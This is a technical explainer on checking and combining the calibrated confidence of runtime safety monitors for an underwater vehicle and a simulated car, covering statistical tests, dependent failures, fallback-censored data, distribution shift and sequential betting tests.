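| Sequential Bayes | 0.328 | 0.572 | 0.760 | 0.140 | 0.220 | 0.917 |

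Sequential Bayes does not use λ, so it has one value per cell.

At λ = 0.5, every combined monitor separated safe from unsafe cases better than either monitor alone. The paper's abstract also claims better calibration, but the vehicle results support that claim less strongly. Only the product and logistic regression had a lower ECE than the state monitor, and the product's advantage (0.107 against 0.111) is far smaller than the variation between splits.

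The drawback of conservatism is clearest for the vehicle's product. Raising λ lowered the product's CCE from 0.184 to −0.080, and the variation between splits was small enough that the product was probably conservative in nearly all of them. However, its ECE almost tripled, from 0.107 to 0.310. When confidence is too low in every bin, the ECE equals the average understatement, so the monitor's confidence was on average about 31 percentage points below the observed frequency of safety. The ROC area hardly changed, but a threshold chosen for a calibrated monitor would trigger the fallback far too often.

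For the car, the same change raised the product's ECE from 0.129 to 0.223 but barely changed its CCE, which went from 0.180 to 0.176. This result differs from the vehicle's because the individual monitors changed differently. In the vehicle, both became much less overconfident about their own assumptions, with CCE falling from 0.26 to −0.04 for the state monitor and from 0.30 to 0.10 for the dynamics monitor. In the car, the state monitor's CCE fell from 0.15 to zero, but the dynamics monitor's only fell from 0.28 to 0.24. As described earlier, the car's dynamics monitor became less conservative in its top bin.

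That bin also determined the product's CCE, so lower confidence elsewhere only raised the ECE. The power product failed for the same reason. Logistic regression was conservative for the car at both settings, probably because it could learn from joint data that a high value from the dynamics monitor meant little.

The tighter limit fits this explanation. The table below shows both limits, computed from the measured errors of the individual monitors. The published limit uses their maximum calibration errors, as the paper prescribes, and the tighter one uses their CCEs. The inputs are averages over bins and splits, so the comparison is approximate.

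| System | λ | Published limit | Tighter limit | Measured CCE of the product against the assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Car | 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Vehicle | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Vehicle | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.08 |

At λ = 0.8 the published limit gets worse for both systems, because it counts added caution as error. The tighter limit falls, but for the car it falls no lower than 0.24, all of which comes from the dynamics monitor.

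Conservatism did not always worsen calibration. The weighted average was so overconfident at λ = 0.5 that lowering the confidences improved both its ECE and its CCE in both systems. For the vehicle, it then had an ECE of 0.120 and a CCE of 0.051, arguably the best compromise of any rule without joint data. But this was because two opposite errors happened to cancel, and they may not cancel elsewhere. For the car, the average still had a CCE of 0.228.

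Sequential Bayes had by far the best ROC area for the vehicle and the worst calibration for the car. Counting similar readings as new evidence could explain both results, since it pushes confidences towards 0 and 1 without necessarily making their ranking worse.

The vehicle results are also based on few runs. The 3,880 test and tuning cases come from 194 runs with 20 moments each, and moments in the same run resemble each other. The paper doesn't specify whether the random split into tuning and test halves kept each run together. If it didn't, the monitors were tested on runs that had partly been used to tune them.

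### Assumptions that fail together

Ruchkin and colleagues defend the independence condition by saying that it was approximately true in their case studies and "is conservative unless the assumptions share a cause of violations". Whether the second claim is right depends on the formula used to combine the confidences.

| Relation between the failures | Both hold | At least one holds |
|---|---|---|
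| They always fail together | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| They fail independently | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| They never fail together | 0.80 | 1.00 |

If both assumptions must hold, the product of their confidences is too low when their failures share a cause (0.81 instead of 0.90), so the estimate is conservative. The product is too high when the failure of one assumption makes failure of the other less likely. The remark is therefore wrong about the direction of the error for the type of formula used in both case studies.

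Combining assumptions with "or" is right for redundant parts. Ruchkin and colleagues mention a system that is safe as long as at least one of its sensors works. If two sensors each work with probability 0.90, the independence rule gives 0.99 for the pair. But if they fail only when murky water blinds both at once, the true probability is 0.90, and the system fails ten times as often as the monitor's estimate implies. The probability of "or" is the sum of the two individual probabilities minus the probability that both hold, so a cautiously low estimate of the subtracted term makes the combined estimate overconfident.

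The case studies could hardly reveal such problems because the simulations drew the starting position independently of the stuck fin, although a stuck fin could later carry the vehicle out of the verified region. In real water, a single cause can break several assumptions. In the position paper, Ruchkin and colleagues point out that a blurry sonar image can make the detector miss an obstacle and ruin its distance estimate. They recommend monitoring all the assumptions about one component together, and expect assumptions about different components to be independent more often.

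Engineers who know nothing about the dependence can still use a lower bound that holds in every row of the table:

$$\Pr(A_1 \wedge \cdots \wedge A_n) \ge \Pr(A_1) + \cdots + \Pr(A_n) - (n-1).$$

If confidence in each of two assumptions is 0.9, confidence that both hold is at least 0.80, because the two doubts of 0.1 can at worst add up to 0.2. For redundant sensors, where only one needs to work, the corresponding lower bound is the larger of the individual probabilities, here 0.90.

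This bound is common in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a framework for writing them, multiplies confidences when each step of the argument is a strict deduction. For other steps it adds the doubts, a method it describes as sound but often highly conservative. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) gives each claim separate amounts of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, and calculates how doubt about one assumption lowers confidence in the final claim.

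When confidences are high, adding doubts gives a result only slightly lower than multiplying confidences. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies both methods to a small part of an argument that an AI model could not help with cyberattacks. For 95% confidence overall, each of the seven components needed about 99.3% confidence with either method. The results differ much more at lower confidences. Seven components at 85% have a product of 0.32, but their doubts add up to more than 1, so the lower bound is zero.

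The bound does not require the assumptions to be independent, but when its inputs are monitor outputs, each monitor's confidence must still be right among cases with the same combined value. For example, strong currents might break the dynamics assumption in 10% of missions and also sweep the particles out of the water. The dynamics monitor always reports 0.9, which is calibrated over all missions. The perception monitor correctly reports 1 in the missions with strong currents, and reports 0.5 in the rest. In strong currents, the bound (0.9 + 1 − 1) and the product are both 0.9, but the dynamics assumption never holds. Only joint data or a better dynamics monitor would reveal the problem.

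### Measuring the dependence

For redundant parts, even a rare common cause can matter more than all the independent failures. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on safety engineering at the Large Hadron Collider, separates the probability q_cc that one cause defeats two protective barriers from their remaining failure probabilities q₁ and q₂. The combined failure probability is then

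$$q_{cc} + (1-q_{cc})\,q_1 q_2.$$

If two barriers fail independently, each once in 100 demands, both will fail together about once in 10,000 demands. A common cause that disables both once in 1,000 demands raises that rate to about 11 in 10,000. Designers can reduce this risk by giving the barriers different physical measurements, technologies, signal paths or power supplies.

Two functions with separate software can still fail together if they share a sensor, so a monitor should not multiply their failure probabilities. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) lets the safety layer of a vehicle use outputs from the learned layer, and proves that the safety guarantee still holds if those outputs come from functions independent of the one being checked. Its example is lane detection and obstacle detection, which read the same sensors but do not use each other's results. A fault in one program then cannot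 spread to the other, but a blinded camera could make both fail.

The most direct measurements of dependence come from language-model agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 missions in which one agent handed its work to another, and scored the results by fixed rules. When both agents used the same model, they failed together in 90% of the missions in which at least one failed. If each agent fails 10% of the time, both fail in about 9.5% of missions, compared with 1% if their failures were independent. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the dependence significantly, but choosing one from a different company brought no significant further reduction. The main test used one fairly small model, so the 90% may not apply to others, but the result is clear evidence against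 counting a second copy of a model as an independent check.

Both papers by Ruchkin and colleagues suggest modelling the dependence with copulas, functions that join separate probabilities into a joint distribution. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that if the chosen type of copula is wrong, more data narrow the confidence interval around the wrong value. Beyond some sample size, the interval's lower limit lies above the true reliability, and nothing in the interval indicates the problem.

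An alternative is to measure how often parts succeed together, then search all joint distributions that fit those measurements, allowing for sampling error. The lowest reliability found becomes the lower bound. For example, if three assumptions each hold 90% of the time and each pair holds together 88% of the time, the individual frequencies alone give a lower bound of 0.70, and multiplying them gives 0.73. Adding the pair frequencies raises the lower bound to 0.86, because the failures must overlap heavily, which limits how many missions can contain a failure.

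On data from a four-stage system, Bhardwaj and colleagues raised the lower bound on reliability from 0.25 to 0.41 by increasing the number of measured frequencies from ten to fourteen. This bound applies to reliability over all missions, whereas a safety monitor needs one for its current readings. To get that, engineers would have to collect joint records for each combination of confidence levels. Even two monitors with ten bins each give 100 combinations, so the vehicle's 194 runs would provide an average of fewer than two runs for each.

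## How can a stated confidence be checked against recorded failures?

The two-value monitor in the earlier example reported a confidence of 0.95 in 800 cases. That confidence implies 40 failures, but the log contains 56. Even a perfectly calibrated monitor's failure count will differ a little from the expected number, so engineers need to know how often chance alone would produce a difference this large.

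### From the log to a verdict

The test for conservatism has four steps:

1. Before looking at the outcomes, group the cases by stated confidence and choose α, the accepted probability of wrongly rejecting a conservative monitor.
2. In each group, count the cases n and the failures k.
3. Compute the probability P of at least k failures if every case were safe with exactly the stated probability p.
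4. Reject the claim of conservatism if P is below α/K in any of the K groups.

The probability in the third step comes from the binomial distribution:

$$P = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i}(1-p)^{i}\,p^{\,n-i}.$$

In the group at 0.95, the expected number of failures is 40 with a standard deviation of √(800 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 6.2, so 56 failures is about 2.6 standard deviations above the expected number. The exact probability of 56 or more is about 0.008. The monitor has two groups, so with α = 0.05 the limit for each is 0.025. Since 0.008 is below this limit, engineers should reject the claim that the monitor is conservative.

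The group at 0.60 had 50 failures, 4.3 standard deviations below the expected 80. This shortfall is not evidence against conservatism, but a two-sided test would reject calibration for this group as well.

Without a correction for the number of groups, an exactly calibrated monitor tested on ten groups at 5% each could have a 40% chance of failing at least one test. The correction makes each test weaker, however. With ten groups the limit would be 0.005, and 56 failures would no longer be enough to reject the claim (it would take 58). The groups therefore have to be fixed in advance. Testing a growing log repeatedly also raises the chance of a false rejection, unless the engineers use a test designed to run continuously.

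Rejecting the claim shows that the confidence is overstated, but not by how much. At a stated confidence of 0.95, the observed overstatement is 2 percentage points. The lower 97.5% confidence limit on the failure rate is about 5.3%, however, so the true overstatement could be as small as 0.3 points.

Failing to reject the claim is also weak evidence for it. If the 800 cases were the only group, 51 or more failures would refute conservatism at the 5% level, 29 or fewer would support it, and 30 to 50 would do neither.

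### What binned errors get wrong

Engineers more often report a binned ECE than a test, and its value is above zero even for a perfect monitor. Random differences between confidence and frequency occur in every bin, and they can't cancel once the formula has removed their signs. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, calculate the effect for a version of ECE that squares the gaps. If a perfectly calibrated model's confidences are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected value with K equal bins and n cases is

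$$\frac{K}{6n}\left(1-\Big(1-\frac{1}{K}\Big)^{n}\right) \approx \frac{K}{6n}.$$

With ten bins and 1,000 cases, this is 0.0017, or a typical gap of about 0.04. If engineers add bins as the data grow, keeping 20 cases in each, the typical gap stays near 0.09.

A maximum over bins has a worse problem, because it tends to select the bin with the largest random error. If ten bins of a perfectly calibrated monitor each have a random error with a standard deviation of 0.04, the largest overstatement among them will average about 0.06. This probably explains some of the instability in the underwater-vehicle results. For the product of the two monitors, Ruchkin and colleagues report an ECE against safety of 0.107 with a standard deviation of 0.03 over their 20 random splits, but an MCE of 0.343 with a standard deviation of 0.18.

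CCE is also a maximum, so noise tends to make a monitor look more overconfident than it is. Errors that cancel inside a bin make it look less overconfident. A CCE slightly above or below zero therefore doesn't establish whether the monitor is conservative.

The choice of bins can hide a fault completely. Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, gives an example with 5,000 samples and an error that cycles between too high and too low 50 times across the range. With 50 equal bins, each bin contains one full cycle, so the measured error is zero although the true error is 0.127. With 303 bins, about 96% of the error is visible. With more than 303, each bin would have too few samples for the test to reach Kipnis's target error rate. The example concerns forecasts of a continuous quantity, so the number 303 doesn't carry over to safe and unsafe outcomes, but the trade-off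 does.

### Newer estimators and tests

Chatterjee and Barber estimate calibration error without bins. They sort the cases by confidence, subtract each case's confidence from its outcome (1 for safe, 0 for unsafe), and multiply each difference by the next one. If the monitor is calibrated, these products average zero, because each difference averages zero and the outcomes are independent. If the confidence is too high in some region, neighbouring differences there are both negative on average, so their product is positive on average. The average product estimates the squared ECE and, in expectation, never exceeds it.

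In a trial on four language models that classify product reviews, this estimate was closer to the reference value than the binned estimates were. Using ten bins worked well for two of the models and badly for the other two.

The ranking test can reject the claim that a safety monitor is calibrated but not the claim that it is conservative, because a confidence that is too low also gives positive products. It also needs many cases to detect a small, steady overstatement. If a monitor always reports about 0.95 and the true frequency is 0.93, the large-sample formula gives roughly 38,000 cases for an even chance of detection at the 5% level. The binomial test needs about 320, because it adds up all the failures in one group and checks only for an excess. The ranking test is better suited to irregular errors that nobody thought to look for.

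No estimator can measure the ECE of every possible monitor. If a monitor never reports exactly the same number twice, each value comes with a single outcome, and the true frequency could vary sharply between the recorded values undetected. Chatterjee and Barber state a theorem that any estimator's worst-case error has a minimum that does not shrink as the sample grows. According to *V-ECE* (2026), an estimator of the ordinary ECE only has to determine whether each confidence is too high or too low, and a mistake matters in proportion to the gap between that confidence and the true frequency.

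Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration*, make it possible to compute a guaranteed upper bound on the ECE by adding a little random noise to the model's output, which smooths the relation between confidence and frequency. On three classification tasks, noise with a scale of about 0.016 hardly changed the area under the ROC curve. But it takes about ten million cases to bring the bound within 0.01 to 0.02 of the true error. The ordinary binned estimate did about as well in three of their four simulated examples. In the fourth, its error stayed large however many cases they added.

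For a strict fallback threshold, even the noise is too large, because it would turn a confidence of 0.999 into about 0.98 on average. It is simpler to have the monitor report only a few fixed values, as histogram binning does. Each value then has its own record, and the binomial test applies directly. However, the monitor can no longer distinguish between cases with the same value.

Another approach is to measure only the errors that affect the decision. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, point out that most decisions depend on whether a probability exceeds a threshold. Their Cutoff Calibration Error is

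$$\sup_{I}\;\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-M)\,\mathbf{1}\{M \in I\}\big]\Big|,$$

where M is the confidence, Y is 1 for a safe case and 0 otherwise, and I is any interval of confidence values. In the two-value example, an interval that contains only 0.95 gives 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016, one that contains only 0.60 gives 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.030, and one that contains both gives 0.014 because the errors partly cancel. The cutoff error is therefore 0.030. Like the ECE, it counts caution as error, so engineers who care about conservatism would have to drop the absolute value and look at overstatements only.

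Rossellini and colleagues prove that this error can be estimated reliably from data. They also prove that acting on the stated confidence adds a loss of at most twice the cutoff error, compared with acting on the best correction that preserves the order of the confidences. Losses are on a scale from 0 to 1. With a threshold of 0.999, a failure has a loss of 0.999 and an unnecessary fallback has a loss of 0.001. A cutoff error of 0.030 therefore allows an added loss of 0.060 per case, equal to 60 unnecessary fallbacks, while always using the fallback has a loss of at most 0.001 per case. At this threshold, the guarantee is informative only if the cutoff error is below about 0.0005. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) proposes a newer measure whose guarantee also covers corrections that change the order.

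### How many cases does a high confidence need?

To support a stated confidence rather than merely fail to refute it, engineers need enough cases that the observed number of failures would be improbable at any lower frequency of safety. With no failures, the condition at the 95% level is pⁿ ≤ 0.05. For p = 0.999 this gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995.$$

The table gives the number of independent cases needed for one group, depending on how many of them fail.

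| Stated confidence | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 0.99 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.999 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

A perfectly calibrated monitor would almost always fail this test. If cases given a confidence of 0.999 really fail once in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failure in 2,995 of them is only 5%. For the monitor to have a 90% chance of passing, the true failure rate would have to be about 1 in 28,000. More data wouldn't help, because no sample can show that a true success rate of 0.999 is above 0.999. Engineers can only support a somewhat weaker claim. For example, if the true success rate is 0.999, about 14,000 cases would usually be enough to show that it is at least 0.998.

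Detecting a large overstatement of confidence takes far less data than confirming that a strict confidence is justified. Suppose a monitor reports a confidence of 0.999 when the true value is 0.995. In 1,000 cases, the stated confidence implies an average of one failure. The probability of four or more failures would be only 2% if that confidence were correct, but it is about 73% at the true rate.

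### Many readings, few runs

All these numbers assume independent cases, but Ruchkin and colleagues' 3,880 readings from the underwater vehicle came from 194 runs with 20 readings each. The readings come from the first 20 seconds of a run, and the safety event for each covers the next 30 seconds, so even the first and last readings refer to periods that overlap by about 11 seconds. If the vehicle gets too close to the pipe during the overlap, both count as failures.

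The formula that reduced ten correlated judges to about 3.5 independent ones gives a rough correction here too. With m readings per run and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, n readings are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. The paper doesn't report ρ. A value of 0.5 would leave about 370 independent cases, and a value of 0.8 about 240.

Treating correlated readings as independent can change the verdict on a monitor. If none of the 3,880 readings had preceded a failure, an engineer who treated them as independent would report a lower limit of 0.9992. With one case per run, the limit would be 0.985. Correlation can also make a well-calibrated monitor look overconfident. If the 800 cases at 0.95 had come from 40 runs of 20 readings with ρ = 0.5, the standard deviation of the failure count would be about 20 instead of 6.2, and the 16 extra failures would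 be within one standard deviation of the expected count.

The safest remedy is to use one reading from each run, as Mao and colleagues do. Engineers can choose it at random or by a rule fixed in advance, such as the first moment at which confidence exceeds 0.95. To use all the readings, engineers can instead resample whole runs and recompute the error each time. Resampling works poorly when failures are rare, because a log with no failures gives the same result in every resample, which makes that result look more certain than it is.

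The ranking test needs the same care because readings a second apart often have similar confidences and the same outcome. Such readings end up next to each other in the sorted list and make the products positive even for a calibrated monitor.

Ruchkin and colleagues' 20 random splits all reuse the same 194 runs, so the spread between splits doesn't measure how much the result would vary with a new set of missions. The same problem can also affect several runs, such as a badly mounted sonar or a week of murky water, in which case there are fewer than 194 independent runs.

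### When the fallback hides the outcome

A monitor that controls the fallback changes the data used to test it. When it reports low confidence and the vehicle switches to the backup controller, engineers cannot observe whether the main controller would have failed. Recording these cases as safe makes the monitor look too cautious, while recording them as failures makes every alarm look justified.

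Leaving out the runs that the fallback interrupted can make an overconfident monitor look conservative. Suppose the vehicle's monitor reports 0.97 at 1,000 moments, each in a different run. In 60 of these runs, confidence drops ten seconds later and the fallback takes over, so the 30-second outcome for the earlier reading is missing. Of the other 940 runs, 10 end in failure. Without the interrupted runs, the observed frequency of safety is 0.989, well above 0.97. But something was already going wrong in the interrupted runs. If half of them would have failed without the fallback, the true frequency is 0.96, which is below the reported 0.97.

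Engineers can always report both extremes, a frequency of 0.99 if none of the interrupted runs would have failed and 0.93 if all of them would have. This range needs no assumptions, but it includes 0.97, so it doesn't show whether 0.97 was too high. Engineers could also redefine the event as "no failure with the monitor and fallback in operation". They can observe that event, and it matters most to the people near the vehicle. But it doesn't show whether the fallback was necessary, so it's of little use for setting the threshold.

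Engineers can use simulation to estimate safely what would have happened without the fallback. They restart the system in the simulator from the recorded moment, with the fallback disabled. The estimate depends on the simulator's accuracy, and if the simulator and the monitor use the same wrong model of the current, they will agree and both be wrong. Engineers can partly check the simulator by also simulating the uninterrupted runs and comparing the results with what happened, although those runs were mostly the easier ones.

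In silent operation, the monitor records its confidence but triggers nothing. If a human or a proven backup steers the vehicle throughout, the recorded outcomes reflect that steering, because the learned controller's commands never take effect. If the learned controller steers and a human stands ready to take over, the outcomes result from the controller's commands until the human intervenes. Interventions then hide what would have happened without them, as the fallback did, and again mostly in the dangerous cases. Safety in this arrangement also depends on how attentive the human is.

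Randomised non-intervention removes the bias from selecting cases, because chance alone decides which ones continue without the fallback. Suppose the fallback would normally take over in 1,000 low-confidence cases, and the engineers let a random 50 continue. If 10 of those 50 fail, the estimated failure rate for all 1,000 is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from 10% to 34%. To combine the 50 cases with the rest of the log, the engineers have to count each one 20 times, because it represents 20 of the original 1,000. This method lets real failures happen, 10 in this example, which is unacceptable if people could be hurt.

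Randomising does the least harm just below the threshold, where continuing and switching have nearly the same expected loss if the monitor's confidence is right. But failures near a strict threshold are so rare that the experiment provides little evidence. At a confidence of 0.998, a thousand randomised cases would produce about two failures. Randomisation is more practical when a failure damages only equipment, or when a second barrier can still stop the system later. For a monitor that checks a language model's text, developers can avoid most of the problem by letting the model finish the flagged answer without showing it to the user or carrying out any action it requests.

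### Near misses and harder tests

Failures are rare, but near misses are more common. The underwater vehicle must stay at least 10 metres from the pipe. Suppose that in 1,000 missions, all with high confidence at the start, it came within 6 metres of this limit 100 times, within 4 metres 30 times and within 2 metres 9 times. The count falls by a factor of a little over three with each 2-metre step. If the pattern continues, about three missions in 1,000 will cross the limit. A stated confidence of 0.999, which allows for only one, would then be doubtful even if the log contained no failures.

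The estimate assumes that failures are extreme cases of the same process that produces near misses. That is plausible for a vehicle that drifts a little in every current, but wrong for a detector that misses an obstacle entirely, because the vehicle may stay well clear of obstacles in every mission until it hits one. Near misses need an objective definition, such as a measured distance, because operators' reports depend on what they notice and choose to record. If the fallback cut some approaches short, the logged distances are larger than they would have been without it.

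Accelerated testing makes failures more frequent by choosing harder conditions. In Ruchkin and colleagues' simulation, the vehicle had a 33% chance of a stuck fin in each mission. Suppose a fin sticks in one mission in 1,000 in real use. At that rate, 194 missions would probably include no stuck fin, while the 194 simulated missions should have included about 64.

The raw failure rate from such a test is far higher than the rate in normal use, so engineers have to weight each case by how common its conditions are in operation. Suppose a fin sticks in a third of test missions but in only 0.1% of operational ones, and that 60% of missions with a stuck fin fail, compared with 1% of the others. The failure rate is about 20% in the test, but 0.001 × 0.60 + 0.999 × 0.01 ≈ 1.1% in operation. Engineers have to apply the same weights within each confidence group, because a monitor calibrated on the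 unweighted test missions will usually be too pessimistic in operation.

The method assumes that engineers know how often each condition occurs in use and that a simulated stuck fin has the same effect as a real one. If fins actually stick once in 100 missions, the failure rate rises to about 1.6%. The weights also can't account for causes of failure that the test didn't include.

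## What happens to the confidence when conditions change?

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which engineers calibrated a monitor and those in which it operates. It can make a confidence wrong even if the system works as before. In the earlier fog example, the vehicle stayed safe on 92% of clear trips and 72% of foggy ones, and a confidence of 0.90 was right overall because only one trip in ten was foggy. If half of the trips are foggy in autumn, the overall frequency of safety falls from 0.90 to 0.82, even though the vehicle is as safe as before in each kind of weather.

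A cautious lower limit does not solve this problem. For 900 safe trips out of 1,000, the lower end of the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is about 0.88, which is still too high. The interval accounts for chance in which trips were drawn from the old mix of weather, but not for a change in the mix. Collecting more trips from the old mix would move the limit towards 0.90, further from the true rate under the new mix. Conformal bounds also lose their guarantee, because a case from the new mix is no longer equally likely to take any rank among the calibration cases.

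A monitor that reported 0.92 confidence in clear weather and 0.72 in fog would stay calibrated however often each occurred. But it would lose its calibration if the relation between weather and safety changed, for example because the fog was thicker or the brakes had worn.

One remedy is to allow for a shift in advance. Robust conformal prediction assumes that the new distribution lies within a stated distance of the old one. If the shift can raise the error rate by at most 8 percentage points, designers who can tolerate 10% errors calibrate the monitor for 2%. A possible rise of 10 points or more would use up the whole 10%. Lin and colleagues tried this method on two simulated cars and estimated that the shift exceeded the planned allowance in every setting. When engineers can't bound the shift beforehand, they have to check the confidence during operation or adjust it as outcomes arrive.

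### Betting against a stated confidence

A monitor that reports 0.99 before every run implies that the probability of failure is at most 0.01. Engineers can check this claim with the binomial test only once, after a fixed number of runs, whereas they can look at the result of a betting test as often as they like.

The test starts with a stake of 1. After each failure it multiplies the stake by 5, and after each success by 0.9595. If the failure probability is exactly 0.01, the average factor is

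$$0.01 \times 5 + 0.99 \times 0.9595 = 0.9999,$$

and it is smaller if failures are rarer. The stake therefore cannot grow on average while the claim is true. Rounding 0.9595 up to 0.96 would make the average 1.0004, and the guarantee would no longer strictly hold.

Engineers reject the claim when the stake reaches 20. If the claim is true, a gambler who plans to stop at that point has an average stake of at most 1 throughout the test. If the stake reaches 20 with probability q, its average is at least 20q, so q is at most 1/20. This bound, called Ville's inequality, holds however long the test lasts. The runs need not be independent, as long as each one has a failure probability of at most 0.01 given everything that happened before it.

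The test rejects if two failures occur in the first seven runs, because 5² × 0.9595⁵ is about 20.3. It also rejects if three occur in the first 47.

The size of the bet determines which errors the test can find. If the true failure rate is 5%, the stake typically takes about 75 runs to reach 20. If the rate is 2%, the claim is still false, but the stake will usually shrink over a long series of runs, because each failure multiplies it by only 5, while the roughly 49 successes per failure together multiply it by about 0.13. A test that multiplied the stake by 2 after each failure and by 0.9898 after each success would detect the 2% rate, but only after about 800 runs.

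Old successes also slow the test down. After 500 runs without a failure, the stake is about one billionth. If the failure rate then rises to 5%, the stake takes nearly 600 more runs to reach 20. Engineers cannot reset the stake to 1 whenever it gets low, because every reset would add another chance of a false rejection. But they can hold back part of the initial stake for later bets.

### Checking a safety proof while the system runs

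Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, use betting to check whether a proof still applies to the deployed system. A supermartingale certificate is a function of the system's state that meets certain conditions. The main condition is that the function's average change at each step stays below a set limit, which usually means it has to fall on average. If the conditions hold, the proof shows, for example, that the system will reach its target or is likely to avoid unsafe states. The proof relies on a model of the system, so a change in the real system can break the main condition.

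The running example is a robot that moves towards a target in steps of 0.01 and slips backwards by the same distance with probability 1/4. The certificate is the distance to the target, which falls by 0.005 per step on average. A single slip does not disprove this, because some slips are expected, so the monitor scores each step and accumulates the evidence. A slip scores ¾ and a forward step scores −¼, so the average is zero if the model is right. The accumulated evidence is called wealth, and the monitor multiplies it by 1 + λW after each step, where W is the score and λ is the size of the bet. For λ = 0.5, the factors are 1.375 after a slip and 0.875 after a forward step. The monitor raises an alarm when wealth reaches 20, which limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm to 5%.

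An alarm is evidence that the proof no longer applies, but the system may still be safe. On the gentlest slope in the tests, the robot loses at most a quarter of its average speed. Because of this slowdown, it no longer meets the required rate of decrease, but it still approaches its target.

The monitor sets λ by predicting the next score from earlier ones. Giacobbe and colleagues compared three ways of weighting the earlier scores: equally, with more weight on recent ones, or with more weight on those from similar states. They also started new bets every 256 observations. In most experiments, the first bet received half of the initial wealth, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth. Dividing the wealth makes it harder for each bet to raise an alarm by itself, and the third has to grow 240-fold to do so.

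Three of the benchmarks were standard control systems: a heated building, a pair of water tanks, and a linear controller that steers a moving mass. The disturbances included weaker heating, a controller that underestimated the temperature, extra water flowing into the tanks, weaker steering and stronger noise. The table shows how many of 50 runs led to an alarm. Where at least half did, the median number of observations before the alarm is in brackets.

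| Disturbance | Equal weights | Recent scores | Similar states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating 8% weaker | 0 | 0 | 50 (3,043) |
| Heating 12% weaker | 0 | 0 | 50 (732) |
| Bursts of water in 35% of steps | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bursts of water in 45% of steps | 0 | 0 | 34 (28,507) |
| Steering 5% weaker | 19 | 12 | 16 |
| Steering 20% weaker | 50 (2,241) | 50 (1,349) | 50 (2,264) |

With heating 8% weaker, the certificate's condition failed in about a quarter of the observations, but the average score over the run was still negative, so a monitor that averages all scores would not bet. A monitor that gives more weight to scores from similar states can find the temperatures at which the condition fails. Across 18 disturbed settings of these three systems, this monitor raised alarms in 84% of runs, compared with 30% for weighting all scores equally and 28% for favoring recent scores.

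Giving recent scores more weight can help detect some temporary faults. In a synthetic test of such faults, weighting all scores equally detected fewer than half of the cases. A mixture of five time scales detected at least half, with a median delay of 914 observations.

Giacobbe and colleagues also tested 16 pairs of neural controllers and learned certificates under disturbances such as slippery terrain, sensor errors and gusts. The version that weighted similar states raised alarms in 43% of runs, and the other two in about 11%. These figures are harder to interpret because the team slowed the systems down to get longer runs, and nobody verified that the certificates hold for the slowed versions even without a disturbance. Some alarms may therefore be unrelated to the disturbances.

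The guarantee limits false alarms but does not ensure that the monitor will detect a fault. Small violations take a very long time to detect. In the paper's bound on detection time, halving the average score quadruples the number of observations. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that the proof still holds, especially early in a mission. Like the monitor by Lin and colleagues, this one also needs to observe the system's true state.

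### Adjusting the margin as errors arrive

Betting can show that an old claim is wrong but does not supply a new one. Adaptive conformal prediction instead changes a monitor's safety margin after each outcome. Lin and colleagues use this method, taken from Gibbs and Candès (2021), to predict how far a vehicle will stay from violating a safety rule.

Suppose a car must stay at least 0.3 metres from a wall. The monitor predicts that the car will stay 0.5 metres away, which leaves 0.2 metres to spare. If the current margin C_t for prediction errors is 0.25 metres, the monitor raises an alarm. When the true distance becomes known, the monitor records an error (e_t = 1) if the predicted distance exceeded the true distance by more than C_t. Otherwise e_t is 0.

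The margin comes from past prediction errors. If the current setting δ_t is 0.1, the margin is large enough to cover 90% of them. After each outcome, the monitor updates this setting:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \gamma(\delta - e_t).$$

Here δ is the target error rate and γ is the step size. Lin and colleagues use δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005. An error therefore lowers δ_t by 0.0045, which widens the margin, and a correct prediction raises δ_t by 0.0005. The two changes balance when one prediction in ten is wrong.

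This balance leads directly to the guarantee. Adding up T updates gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t - \delta = \frac{\delta_1 - \delta_{T+1}}{T\gamma}.$$

If δ_t falls to zero or below, the monitor has to use an infinite margin, which makes an error impossible and pushes δ_t back up. The setting can therefore never fall below −γ, and

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t \le \delta + \frac{\delta_1+\gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

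With a starting value of δ₁ = 0.1, the last term is 21/T, so the error rate is at most 20.5% over 200 steps, 12.1% over 1,000 steps and 10.2% over 10,000 steps. A similar but much looser bound (181/T) limits how far the rate can fall below the target.

The derivation uses no probability, so the bound holds however the conditions change and however bad the predictor is. This generality is also a weakness, because the bound can hold even when the margins are useless. For example, a monitor would have an error rate of exactly 10% if it used an infinite margin for nine steps and then a margin that is sure to be wrong on the tenth.

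The bound applies to an average over time, not to the present moment. The 121 errors it allows in 1,000 steps may all come in sharp corners, or all when the monitor raises no alarm. If the monitor raises an alarm in 800 of the 1,000 steps, more than half of the other 200 could be errors, and any of them could be a violation that the monitor failed to predict. Lin and colleagues prove a safety bound for periods without any alarm, but that is also an average over the whole period.

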